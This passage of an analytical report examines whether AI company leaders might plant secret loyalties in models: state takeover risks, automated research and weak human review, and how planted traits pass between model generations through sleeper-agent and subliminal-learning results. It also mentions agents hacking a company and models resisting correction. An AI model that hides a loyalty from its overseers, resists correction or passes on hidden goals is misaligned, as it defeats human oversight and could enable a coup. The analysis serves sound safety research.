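OpenBrain's chief executive fears losing his position, while Reeves fears that weapons will be misused, and would fear this even if his own position were secure for life. Reeves's motive is easier to respect, but it requires him to go further. Quiet influence over a committee might satisfy someone who wants to avoid being sidelined, but to prevent misuse, Reeves needs the weapons themselves to obey him, and he has to use that obedience when the president gives an order he can't accept. Both characters are fictional, so their fates aren't evidence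 about real people, but Reeves's example shows that a well-meant reason for planting a loyalty could lead to an armed coup. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid merging AI projects unless other risks make it necessary, and to design any merged project so that its head can't do what Reeves did.

Kastner gives one real precedent for a leader's fear of the state, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In Kastner's summary, Oppenheimer lost his security clearance once he was no longer needed and had started to oppose nuclear proliferation. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which in 1949 recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 and revoked it the following June, after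 a hearing that covered his past communist associations and his advice on the bomb. He kept his academic post but lost access to secret information, and with it most of his influence on nuclear policy. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

The head of an AI company could conclude from this that a state will rely on a technical leader while it needs him and discard him when he objects. The comparison suits Reeves better than a chief executive, though. Oppenheimer worked on a government project and owned no part of it, while the founder of an AI company has shares, lawyers and customers to protect him. Nearly nine years also passed after Hiroshima before Oppenheimer lost his clearance. The most relevant difference is that the government could do without Oppenheimer because the bombs worked just as well without him, while a leader with secretly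 loyal models would have made sure that they didn't work as well without him.

### Could the US government take over an AI company?

American law makes a sudden takeover harder than these stories suggest. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The original Act also let him requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president could use the Act to demand a company's products much more easily than to take over the company. It is far from settled whether he could use it to make a developer supply a model on terms the developer had rejected.

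President Truman tried a more direct method in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he couldn't do this without authority from Congress. The government had held the mills for less than eight weeks. The ruling restrains only a president who acts alone, and Congress could still authorise a seizure. While the government held the mills, it asked the companies' own presidents to stay on and run them, because it had nobody else who could. That supports one detail of Kastner's story, in which the chief executive keeps a seat on the committee that takes away his powers.

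The closest any recent government has come to forcing an AI company to give up control over its model was in February 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to the department's terms. If he didn't, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it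 off from the department's contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The administration did not try to take over the company. The threat to use the Act was still real enough to worry an executive. Hegseth was proposing to override a company's decision about how its customers could use its model, though not to change its ownership or management.

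Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 27 August the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the government had abandoned its central claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after the department installed them. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges required no proof of malice, and it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes a broader holding, that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had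 no access to it afterwards.

The takeover argument rests on a similar premise, that a state can run a model on its own machines without fully controlling what the developer trained into it. But the dispute was about openly stated limits, and it gives no evidence that anyone planted a hidden one. Anthropic had written its two restrictions into a usage policy that it could not technically enforce, and the California court saw no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

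It is undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or alter it after installation. If a company in good standing can't reach its own model inside a defence network, a chief executive whom the state had removed would be unlikely to.

Anthropic declared its limits openly and lost government business for it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. A cynical executive might instead conclude that he should secretly build his preferences into a model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer argues for the department and objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A secret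 loyalty would be an extreme example of what worries him, because the department wouldn't know that the supplier had reserved any control.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the request, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

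### Accords, stakes and calls for confiscation

The administration's other moves in autumn 2026 were milder. On 29 September executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord that calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on model behavior. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that signing was voluntary, that the accord appears to have no legal force and that nothing published so far gives the new body a role in enforcing it. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders have asked for it.

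This is very different from Kastner's committee, whose members vote on a company's decisions. But the Force may become more important than it looks. It has 120 days to report on what role the government should play in managing AI, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. One of its four members is Emil Michael, the defence under secretary who negotiated with Amodei before the talks failed.

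The government might also become a shareholder. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked whether it would do so. His precedent was the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not come with a board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 per cent, while a source said in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

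Outside the government, some people want much more. The journalist Spencer Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), and three days later opposed generous compensation for the owners in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed prison terms of 20 years for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes milder ideas, including "golden shares" that would let a government veto decisions when public safety is at stake. Adam Thierer argues against any public control or ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

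These proposals would threaten a leader in very different ways, and a secret loyalty would help him against only some of them.

| What the state does | Nearest example | Would a secret loyalty help the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a minority stake | Intel in 2025 | Hardly, because he keeps his job and his powers |
| Compels the company to supply its models | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act | Somewhat, if the models quietly avoided uses he opposed |
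| Gives a committee power over the company's decisions | Kastner's fictional committee | Probably the most, because he stays near the models after losing formal control |
| Nationalises the company and removes him | Ackerman's proposal | Only if the state keeps his models and they act without his instructions |
| Bans the technology | Sanders's proposal | No, because nobody would be running the models |

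A secret loyalty would help most against the measures in the middle. Of these, American officials have seriously threatened only compelled supply. Calls for nationalisation and for a ban come from critics outside the administration. A chief executive who feared Sanders's proposal would gain more from hiring lobbyists than from a secret loyalty.

### Contracts, audits and prison

Events in 2026 support the objection that governments prefer contracts and voluntary agreements to takeovers. A government that buys access to a model gets most of the benefit without running a laboratory, and it can use competition between suppliers to its advantage. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other vendors to choose from.

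But the motive depends on what a leader expects, and he may expect the government to change its mind. OpenBrain's chief executive acts while officials are still underestimating AI, because he foresees how they will react to the next generation. The administration declined to regulate AI companies in September, but in February it had threatened to compel one of them. An executive who remembers this could reasonably doubt that the government will still prefer contracts after the first real crisis.

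The leader would still have legal ways to resist, though they are slow and uncertain. The steel companies got their mills back by going to court, and Anthropic won one of its two cases. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have ended the disagreement without giving either side control over the other.

The second objection is that a takeover would bring in the people most likely to discover the loyalty. Officials who had just taken a company from its founder would have strong reason to check whether he had made its models secretly loyal to himself, and they could get help from rival companies and intelligence agencies. A private company's board could rarely get such help.

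It isn't clear how well the government could detect a secret loyalty. The Department of Defense vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, and it had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026. But background checks on a company reveal little about its models' dispositions, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Davidson and colleagues warn that even intensive testing at purchase could come too late if AI systems inside the company were already loyal to its leader and worked hard to make later ones pass.

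The safest course for the state would be to retrain the models from a version from before the suspected tampering, or to build new ones with its own staff. Both would take time, and a government that had seized a company for fear of losing a race with China might not be willing to wait. In Kastner's story, nobody will consider switching off the best system available, whatever the rival chief executives say. Kastner still thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing unintended goals. The objection is therefore strong if the government has prepared by requiring openness from companies early on, but much weaker if it takes over in a panic.

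The third objection is that deceiving the state carries heavier penalties than deceiving a board. A chief executive who deceives his directors mainly risks his job and a lawsuit. If he deceives the state, he could be prosecuted for making false statements to federal officials, punishable by up to five years in prison, or for deliberately making defective defence material to obstruct national defence, punishable by up to ten. Courts have never decided whether a secretly loyal model counts as defective material, but prosecutors would surely argue that it does.

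The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because concealing something this important from a listed company's shareholders could be securities fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 25 years. The greater difference may be in the investigators' powers. A law firm hired by a board can ask for documents and interviews, while a state can search homes, tap phones and offer immunity to anyone who testifies.

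This should weigh most heavily on the people whose help a leader would need. An engineer might do a chief executive a questionable favour in a quarrel with the board, but would have much more to lose by helping him deceive the armed forces. OpenBrain's chief executive lacks the expertise to plant the loyalty himself and doesn't feel able to ask his staff for something that might be treason, so he asks an AI system that never refuses. He could not have done so if people still did most of the company's research.

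## What would a secret loyalty add to a leader's command of automated AI research?

The fictional head of OpenBrain can plant a loyalty because AI systems already do his company's research. By autumn 2026, real companies had partly automated their research. At Anthropic, AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) wrote most of the code, while people still decided what to research and which models to release. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this trend could, if it went far enough, lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

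Whoever that system obeyed would control what the company did with its computing power. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes an estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than is being made today. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power behind Anthropic's AI research went to safety work in one week of July 2026. A leader whose agents ran the research could raise that share, cut it to zero or move the computing power to a project of his own.

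He would also set the pace of research, and so decide how long rivals, regulators and his own safety staff had to react. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic expects an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. Above all, he would decide how to train the next models. Research models that were loyal to him could make the other models they build loyal too, whereas a loyal sales assistant could tilt only one kind of decision in his favour.

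### Researchers who can refuse

At a company of human researchers, a leader can't do any of this alone. A researcher who dislikes an instruction can ask what it is for, refuse it, resign or go to a regulator.

One resignation can matter a good deal. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that within about a week the heads of several AI companies were urging a slower pace. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* credits Coxon with starting much of that debate. (He had help from events, since OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face in July.)

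Staff can also act together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, had signed a statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Coxon and the signatories objected to the speed and danger of AI development, not to any leader's private scheme. But an executive who wanted help with such a scheme would have to seek it from people like them.

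An AI agent can't resign, but its developers could train it to refuse. Davidson and colleagues want research agents to decline to insert hidden loyalties into other models. They concede that this is hard to specify, because staff who study how to audit models have legitimate reasons to make similar requests. As one solution, they suggest that agents help with ambiguous work only after several people have approved it. An agent's refusal would still be less dependable than a person's, because whoever controlled the agent's training could remove its tendency to refuse.

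### Why hide what he could simply order?

A chief executive who wants faster research or more computing power for a favourite project can already order it, so a secret loyalty would add nothing. If he wants a better private adviser than anyone else has, exclusive access would be enough. He might even get research agents that openly answer only to him, which Davidson and colleagues think may be easy to demand in a private company. He would then need secret loyalties only in the models those agents built for other people.

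A secret loyalty inside the research division therefore makes sense only if the leader wants something his colleagues would object to and could stop. He might want such a loyalty for three reasons: he shares command with other people, his orders leave records, and he may fear that another insider will act first.

Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Chief executives share these decisions with chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policy, and safety and security committees. Co-founders and directors may also have a say, and security staff control who can access the models. If the chief executive openly asked for agents that put his wishes first, any of these people could resist.

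A hidden loyalty would let him leave this arrangement in place and still get his way more often. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Their model can describe a chief scientist who has to approve an agent's proposals. Let E be the probability that she works out which option is best, and e the probability that the agent knows. She chooses when she knows and accepts the agent's proposal when only it knows, so the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If the agent always knows the answer and she works it out in one case out of ten, the agent effectively decides the other nine.

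The chief scientist accepts the agents' proposals because she believes their aims are close enough to her own. In the model, someone who expects a greater conflict of interest puts more effort into investigating for herself. If the chief scientist learned that the agents worked for the chief executive, she might start working out six cases in ten herself, leaving the agents to decide only four. She would go on trusting them if the loyalty stayed secret.

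Some evidence suggests that people do defer in this way. Anthropic researchers ran a trial on judgement calls in research, in which they covertly assigned each participant's AI agent to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time, according to Pistillo and colleagues. How much the agents influenced those choices depends on how often participants would have chosen the same option anyway.

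Shared command is the strongest of the three reasons for secrecy, but it applies only to a leader who doesn't already dominate his colleagues. Such a leader can also openly try to persuade them, promote his allies, or dismiss a chief scientist who keeps saying no. A capable chief scientist is also the person most likely to notice if research keeps turning out the way the chief executive wanted.

A chief executive whose models were already secretly loyal to him would not need to keep ordering them to favour him. Orders to agents leave an unusually full record. On Anthropic's main internal platform, an automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators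 work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees, Ghaffary reports. Repeated orders to favour the chief executive would create evidence against him that a court or the board's lawyers could search years later.

But somebody has to train the model to favour the leader, and that also leaves a record. He would be replacing many slightly embarrassing records of his instructions with one that could end his career. The model's later actions on his behalf would still appear in its transcripts, though without any instruction from him. He would gain only a little deniability, since an investigator who found that the model kept helping one man would have an obvious suspect.

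A leader who doesn't particularly want a secretly loyal model might still fear that someone else at the company does. As agents take over research, a chief scientist or head of infrastructure would need fewer accomplices to plant a secret loyalty, just as the chief executive would. The leader might conclude that one of them will do it if he doesn't, and that research agents already loyal to him could block later attempts. If the others reason the same way about him, each has a motive to act first, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

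This is conjecture, and no such race is publicly known. Insiders sometimes turn against a chief executive. Ilya Sutskever did so at OpenAI, but he took his evidence to the board.

The comparison with an arms race also fails in an important way because a chief executive, unlike a state, can give orders to a potential rival such as his chief scientist. He can require several people to approve any change to a model's training, bring in auditors and dismiss anyone he distrusts. Davidson and colleagues recommend checks between senior officials, and say that no small group of executives should have much stronger AI research tools than everyone else. Such measures would protect him from a rival at far less risk than making models secretly loyal to himself.

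Safeguards against a rival would also bind the leader. Fear of a rival therefore explains a secret loyalty only if the leader thinks the safeguards would fail or doesn't want them applied to himself. If he warned about disloyal colleagues but opposed controls that covered everyone, his fear would look like a pretext.

Pistillo and colleagues worry that companies will hand research to misaligned AI agents, which will pass their unintended goals on to the models they help to train. This is a poor reason for a leader to make the models secretly loyal to himself first, since he couldn't be sure of their loyalty to him either. He could still treat it as a reason if he expects the models to end up serving somebody's goals and would prefer that they serve his.

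### How far automation had gone by November 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's posts and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Pistillo and colleagues collected many of them and calculated how little agent activity people review.

| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote at Anthropic, November 2026 | Over 90 per cent | Share of the code that the company merged into its codebase |
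| AI research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, August 2026 | 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February | The company's ratings of its own work, from Slack messages and other records |
| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish alone at OpenAI, October 2026 | 46 per cent, up from 23 per cent in March | The company's estimates of success and of how long a person would have needed |
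| Agent transcripts that reach human safety reviewers at Anthropic | About 50 a week, or 0.0001 per cent at most | Pistillo and colleagues' calculation from the company's figures |
| Agent coding sessions that OpenAI escalates for review | 0.001 to 0.01 per cent | Their inference from a company post of March 2026 |

The share of code is a poor measure of who directs the research, since an agent can write thousands of lines to carry out one person's idea. The 26 per cent is more informative, but it is easy to misread. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of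 the research was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

An average across a company can also hide differences between its projects. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people might be involved in most of a company's research while agents lead every task in one line of it. A leader who wanted a secretly loyal model would need very few people involved in the work on that model, but wouldn't need the whole company to be automated.

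OpenAI's results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. The company warned that some of the improvement since March might have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

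Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues estimated it. The company said that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies a weekly total of between 50 million and 100 million, of which people review about 50. To be cautious, Pistillo and colleagues put human review at less than 0.01 per cent of agent activity across both companies. This figure covers only dedicated safety review. Researchers also see some of the rest when they look at what their own agents produce.

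Nearly all these numbers come from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in January 2026 that evidence on automated research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The main outside check since then came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

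METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, and that METR's own team disagreed on some points. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

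Anthropic expects this to change. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

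### Staff leverage and timing

When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. By that rough measure, the agents were very valuable, but staff had plenty of leverage. A walkout on the scale that OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would still have been ruinous.

People also supplied most of the ideas. The researchers who handled the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights, Infobae reports. People set OpenAI's research priorities, assessed the results and decided whether to develop or deploy a system, while agents rarely did high-level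 planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Employees are therefore losing leverage unevenly. Engineers whose work agents can do are losing it first, while senior scientists who choose research directions and approve results are keeping it. A chief executive shares command with these scientists and might fear them as rivals. Automation could leave him with fewer colleagues to worry about, but each of them would matter more.

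Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate these people's decisions too. Suppose human decisions take up a fifth of the time a project needs and agents do the rest. If the agents became ten times faster, the project would take 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28 of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. If agents then took over half of the human part at the same speed, it would be about 5.3 times as fast, and with no people at all it would be ten times as fast. As human steps are removed, each one that remains takes up a larger share of the project's time. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. But people can refuse during those waits, so a company that removes the waits to save time also removes a check on its leader, whether or not he wants that.

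In late 2026, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would probably still have needed help from people who could expose him. His motive should grow as agents become more valuable and his staff less able to resist, but it may stop growing before the last researcher leaves. If nobody at the company could object any longer, he could give the agents orders openly and would need secrecy only from directors, customers and the state. Within the company, a secret loyalty would be most useful while agents do most of the work but a few people still have to approve it. Pistillo and colleagues say that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors, with no people involved, between 2027 and 2028. If the companies are right, the period when people still have to approve the agents' work could be short.

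Companies could keep humans necessary for longer by refusing to hand certain decisions to AI. Anthropic has said that it is considering mandatory human approval for some decisions, but not which ones. It also bars each new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and Dario Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Requiring approval from any competent person helps against misaligned AI, but it helps against a disloyal chief executive only if the approver is someone else who is secure enough to refuse him.

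## Why would it matter that a loyalty can pass to successor models?

AI companies replace their models often. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a secret loyalty confined to one model would soon be useless to a company leader, because staff and customers would move on to the next one. The leader would have to plant it again in every new model and risk exposure each time.

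If AI research is automated and AI systems train their own successors, a loyalty that a company leader planted once could pass from each generation to the next without further action from the leader.

### From the research division to the army

Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a chief executive's obedient AI researchers make one generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next. Eventually the company's models help develop AI for ministries and armed forces, and those systems are loyal to him as well.

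A leader has to order the loyalty only once, because each model is then disposed to pass it on and has the job of training its successor. The loyalty also spreads widely, because a company runs many copies of the same model and an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems.

The authors think secret loyalties matter even in models used only inside an AI company, because those models will build the ones that other institutions use. If one company were far ahead of the rest, it might be both the main supplier of military AI and the only organisation with the skill to vet it.

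A loyalty that passes to successor models is more tempting to plant because the leader has to risk planting it only once. Suppose that each planting carries a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. A leader who planted a loyalty separately in five generations would have a 41 per cent chance of getting caught at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), while one who planted it once would face only a 10 per cent chance. This comparison makes the strong assumption that nobody finds the loyalty later.

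It also means that a loyalty planted for a modest reason could have large effects. A chief executive who is worried about his directors needs a loyal model only where the directors work. If the loyalty passes to later models and the company sells those to the state, he also gains influence over government ministries. Even if he didn't seek that influence when he planted the loyalty, he would have it the next time he felt threatened.

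A loyalty that passes to successor models should appeal most to a leader who expects AI to shape the coming decades and doubts that anyone else can be trusted with it. A leader mainly worried about next year's board meeting gains little from a loyalty that lasts ten model generations. Inheritance also gives the leader with the longer view a reason to wait until models train their successors, since a loyalty planted while people still do the training has no reliable way of reaching the next model.

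### When could a secret loyalty first lead to catastrophe?

Banerjee, who writes about protecting AI systems from tampering, addressed this question in a May 2026 essay. He argues that a secret loyalty could cause catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once, which he calls the loyalty, concealment and capability-and-affordance conditions.

The loyalty condition is that the principal can make the model loyal in the way he intends. The model has to understand what he wants, and the training mustn't accidentally teach it something else. For example, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Banerjee imagines someone trying to make a model subtly favour North Korea's leader, but instead producing one that supports authoritarian governments in general and so reveals its bias. He nonetheless thinks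 that current models meet this condition or soon will, because planted loyalties didn't affect other behaviour in the experiments he cites. But those experiments mostly concerned narrow loyalties, so they are weaker evidence about the broad kind that a leader would find most useful.

The concealment condition requires the model to be able to hide its loyalty from its developers and other legitimate overseers. Banerjee is least sure of this condition. A company can monitor much of what a model writes as it reasons, which it can't do with a person's private thoughts, and can deny the model any unmonitored way to communicate. He expects the company's advantage to shrink as models improve.

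The capability-and-affordance condition is that the model is capable enough to advance its principal's goals and has the affordances to do so, meaning opportunities that come with its position, such as access to a company's training systems. A brilliant model that only answers trivia questions has almost no affordances, while a model that runs a ministry's payroll has many but may not be able to exploit them.

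Banerjee names three abilities that could each be enough for a secretly loyal model to cause catastrophic harm: automating AI research, persuading people better than any human can, and controlling robots or other physical systems. He thinks automated research will come first, because he finds the worry about persuasion fairly speculative and expects physical control to take longer. A model that can train its successors could pass on its loyalty, behave impeccably itself, and leave harmful action to a later generation with more power. He therefore treats automated research as the earliest threshold for catastrophic harm, even though the harm might come much later. By late 2026 companies hadn't clearly crossed that threshold, since people still chose the research directions and approved the results.

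He also argues that a loyalty must resist later training to survive. If someone plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year of training, the remaining three months of ordinary training might remove it even if nobody suspects it exists. Planting it at the very end would not reliably avoid this, because companies keep training their models after release. The principal therefore needs a model that resists attempts to change it, which alignment researchers call an incorrigible model.

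That would be a problem for the principal too. A model that resists everybody's corrections would resist his, even if he were trying to fix a slight misunderstanding of what he wanted. He would want a model that only he could correct. That disposition is more complicated to instil, so more can go wrong when one generation tries to pass it to the next.

### How long would the chain last?

If each handover from a model to its successor independently preserves the loyalty with probability q, the loyalty survives n handovers with probability qⁿ.

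| Chance that one handover preserves the loyalty (q) | Survives 5 handovers | Survives 10 handovers | Handovers until it has probably been lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 69 |

These values of q are illustrative, because nobody has measured it for a secret loyalty. They show that small differences in reliability matter a great deal. A method that works nine times out of ten each time would fail about 41 per cent of the time over five generations. "Lasting control" would require much higher reliability than that.

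The handovers may not be independent either. Suppose a leader thinks his method is equally likely to be good (q = 0.99) or poor (q = 0.7). The average is 0.845, and at that rate the loyalty would survive five independent handovers with probability 0.43. But a good method would probably be good every time and a poor one poor every time. If so, the probability of surviving all five is the average of 0.95 and 0.17, which is 0.56. This kind of uncertainty makes a loyalty more likely to survive many handovers than the simple formula predicts.

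A single difficult handover would have the opposite effect. Four handovers at 0.99 followed by one at 0.3 give only 0.29. The most likely difficult handover is a change of base model, which is the model a company has after the first and most expensive stage of training, before it adapts the model to particular uses. Several successive products can share a base model, but the company eventually trains a new one from scratch.

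### What happens when one model trains another?

The experiment people cite most often on this question is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The safety training of the time didn't remove the behaviour. This was early evidence that a planted behaviour can survive later training of the same model, but the experiment didn't test whether it can pass to a successor.

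Research on inheritance itself began in 2025, when Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything other than numbers and trained another copy of the model, the "student", on the rest. The student often came to favour the same animal, although this training data contained only numbers.

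The effect depended on a shared base model. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a love of owls passed between models with the same base but not, for instance, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters everything it writes, including lists of numbers. A student model that learns to imitate those numbers picks up a similar shift, and with it the love of cats. A model from another family represents concepts differently, so for that model the same quirks in the numbers have no connection with cats. The researchers tested this by shifting the activity of a model called OLMo in OLMo's own direction for a given trait. This generally helped it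 predict what an OLMo model with that trait would write, but made it worse at predicting the numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

Later studies broadly agree. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that hidden traits passed much more weakly between different models than within one model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found only weak transfer between different base models. They discuss a related effect that crosses between models more easily, in which the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing numbers. Follow-up work attributed this effect to faint hints of the trait in the text, which people and AI judges can often spot. The transfer that is hardest to detect therefore seems to work mainly between closely related models.

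Researchers have also argued about whether subliminal learning is a real feature of how models learn. In June 2026 Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a form of training that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to the model. In their tests the effect vanished when they retrained the whole model. Feng and colleagues overturned this in November. With about 26,000 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for a student with the smallest possible add-on. With 500,000 examples, full retraining also passed the preference on strongly. So whether the same data transmits a trait can depend on ordinary technical choices, which a company might change between generations for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

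Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex traits than a favourite animal, and mention secret loyalties among their reasons. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which the teachers did about 95 per cent of the time. Students trained only on the teachers' numbers did it 23.5 per cent of the time, and never for men's names. In another test, a teacher that cheated in nearly every game against a chess program produced students that cheated in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the untrained model. Complicated and conditional traits can therefore pass to students, but they are much weaker there than in the teachers.

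A teacher model's traits didn't pass to a student with a different base model in the one case the team tested. A teacher that was good at counting letters roughly doubled the accuracy of students from its own family. A student from another family scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as before, although it reached 81 per cent when the researchers taught it the task directly.

### Ten generations of owls

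Most of these experiments stop after one handover. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Their students did so in 56 per cent of answers and the tenth generation in 21 per cent, while the original model never did.

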